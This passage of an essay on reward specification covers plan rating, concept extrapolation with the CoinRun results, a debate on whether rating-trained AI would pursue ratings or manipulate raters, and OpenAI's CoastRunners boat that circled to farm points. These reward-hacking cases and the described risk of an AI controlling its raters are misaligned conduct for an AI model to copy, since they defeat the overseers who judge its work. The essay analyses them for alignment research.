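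Rating plans before the agent carries them out, as ReQueST does, is the most direct answer to the argument. It works only if the simulator accurately represents the situations a plan would lead to and raters can recognise harm. Raters would have approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The danger is greatest for agents that take hard-to-undo actions without anyone's approval, and much smaller for a chatbot whose answers people can read before acting on them.

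### When features come apart

Asking about a plan is easier if the system can tell what is unclear about it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has worked on this with Rebecca Gorman. They call it "model splintering" when the concepts of one model of the world break down in another, and "value splintering" when a reward function depended on those concepts. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept over into the new model.

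In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that gets its reward from images labelled happy or sad. Every smiling person in the images has the word "happy" written across the picture, and everyone else has "sad". The AI then becomes able to change the text, so the word no longer has to match the person's expression.

| Image | Reward if text matters | Reward if expression matters | Average |
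|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not smiling, "happy" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not smiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labelled images are all of the kinds in the top and bottom rows, so both rewards fit them equally well. Armstrong proposes that the AI notice this, keep both rewards and ask a person which one is meant. A single answer about an image from a middle row would settle the question. Until then, an AI that maximises the average of the two rewards would make images of smiling people with "happy" written on them, because these score well on both.

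Inverse reward design also keeps several possible rewards, but it needs the designers to supply the candidates, which here come from new, unlabelled data. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another, where the labelled examples are a zero above a zero and a one above a one. If new images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "the top digit" and "the bottom digit". The candidates are different if new images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

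Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a thousand candidate reward functions, but no answer can identify one that isn't among the candidates.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in the video game of the same name. The player runs from left to right past monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere. The new method explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and produced two candidate rewards. In one version, a person chose between them. The other, which the researchers call prudent, maximised their average.

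| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| New method, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| New method, after one human answer | 71.7% |

The standard player often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the new player turned back for the coin. This is good evidence that one answer can correct a reward when the right candidate is available, but it doesn't justify the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". The new player still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels and, unlike the standard player, had extra practice in the changed levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the researchers tested it on only one game.

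More varied training data can solve the same problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a level during training, the player learned to find it anywhere. This is simpler, but someone has to know in advance that the coin's position needs to vary. Armstrong's method is meant for features that nobody thought to vary. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong was still seeking funds for a small team to develop rigorous solutions, so a general method seems some way off.

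### Would a trillion examples be enough?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre, who suggested a trillion examples of happiness, adds that the vagueness of his own idea of happiness may even help, because many precise versions would be acceptable. John Wentworth replies with an example in which Alice wants a "flurgle", a made-up word that might mean a chair, a petunia or a volcano, and Bob hands her a petunia. He argues that Alice's uncertainty about what she wants doesn't mean that any of the three will do. Tyre answers that a trillion examples are more like a million rounds of twenty questions than like one undefined word.

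Tyre seems right about the amount of information. Wentworth's main objection, though, is that the examples are evidence about ratings rather than happiness. He expects a capable AI to learn roughly what people mean by happiness even without labels. But training on ratings rewards whatever gets a high rating, so it favours an AI that pursues ratings wherever they differ from happiness.

He thinks ratings and happiness often differ. Someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in queues may find that the queues make up only 30% of the memory, and will rate the day accordingly. Random mistakes average out as the data grow, but mistakes like this one form a pattern that a model can learn. If raters make such mistakes in 1% of cases, a trillion examples include 10 billion that fit the ratings better than they fit happiness. Collecting more ratings therefore strengthens the evidence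 for the wrong concept, which is how people rate their days rather than how happy they were.

Tyre objects that training would also punish the worst ways of getting high ratings, such as forcing raters to press the approval button. Wentworth answers that the rules "don't harm people" and "don't do what the raters will mark down" would pass this training equally well. The rules differ only when the AI can control the raters. Tyre concludes that the AI has to generalise far enough to get from "don't stab people" to respecting their bodies in general, but not so far that it treats every example as information about the raters. He is only partly persuaded that training would make it generalise too far.

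Wentworth argues that even raters who knew everything wouldn't fully solve this. Happiness and high ratings would then go together throughout training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did, so the data wouldn't show which one the AI had learned to pursue.

Wentworth's claim is close to true by definition for the reward model, since the model's loss measures only how well it predicts raters' choices. Whether a policy trained on that reward would come to pursue ratings as a goal is more speculative, and neither of them offers an experiment that would settle the question.

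Some questions have no existing answer that ratings could reveal. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature led to a quantity in physics and also to the study of how hot people feel. Examples of how people used the word before thermometers wouldn't show whether a new heating system should control the physical quantity or how hot people feel, so someone has to choose.

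### Written rewards extrapolate too

A developer could avoid ratings by writing the reward as a formula. The formula would have a definite value everywhere, but the developer's belief that it measures what they want would still be based on familiar cases.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a misspecified reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they get points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, which seemed reasonable because people normally try to finish. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

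OpenAI suggests that a little human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also suggests inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warns that this would be an extrapolation too. If leaving the road loses 1 point in every racing game in the data and a shortcut across the grass gains 5, a reward learned from those games would favour the shortcut even in a new setting where leaving the road kills someone. OpenAI also warns that a neural network might give high rewards to situations that match no sensible goal, just as a classifier gives high scores to the dog images.

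### Saying where a reward applies

Learned and written rewards can both fail outside familiar cases, so anyone who specifies one should also state the range where they expect it to hold. For the chatbot, that could be answers of 100 to 400 words to the kinds of prompt that raters saw. The statement should also list features that always occurred together in the data, such as politeness and accuracy, because an answer can be within the range on each feature and still combine them in a new way. For the boat race, the range might include only boats that keep moving along the course.

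The specification also has to cover edge cases. If the chatbot's reward stops rising at 400 words, a KL penalty can keep longer answers about as common as they were before optimisation. A steep penalty on length would prevent padding more reliably, but it could make the chatbot refuse requests for 1,000 words. A robot's developer has to choose what the robot does when it is unsure.

The specification should name who decides on cases beyond the reward model's range, and when they decide. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand. For chatbot answers, checking a sample afterwards is usually enough. If a chatbot writes 100,000 answers a day and 1% are longer than 400 words, people can't read all 1,000 long answers before they go out. But they could rate 50 a day, and after a month the developer would have 1,500 ratings to refit the reward model and extend its range.
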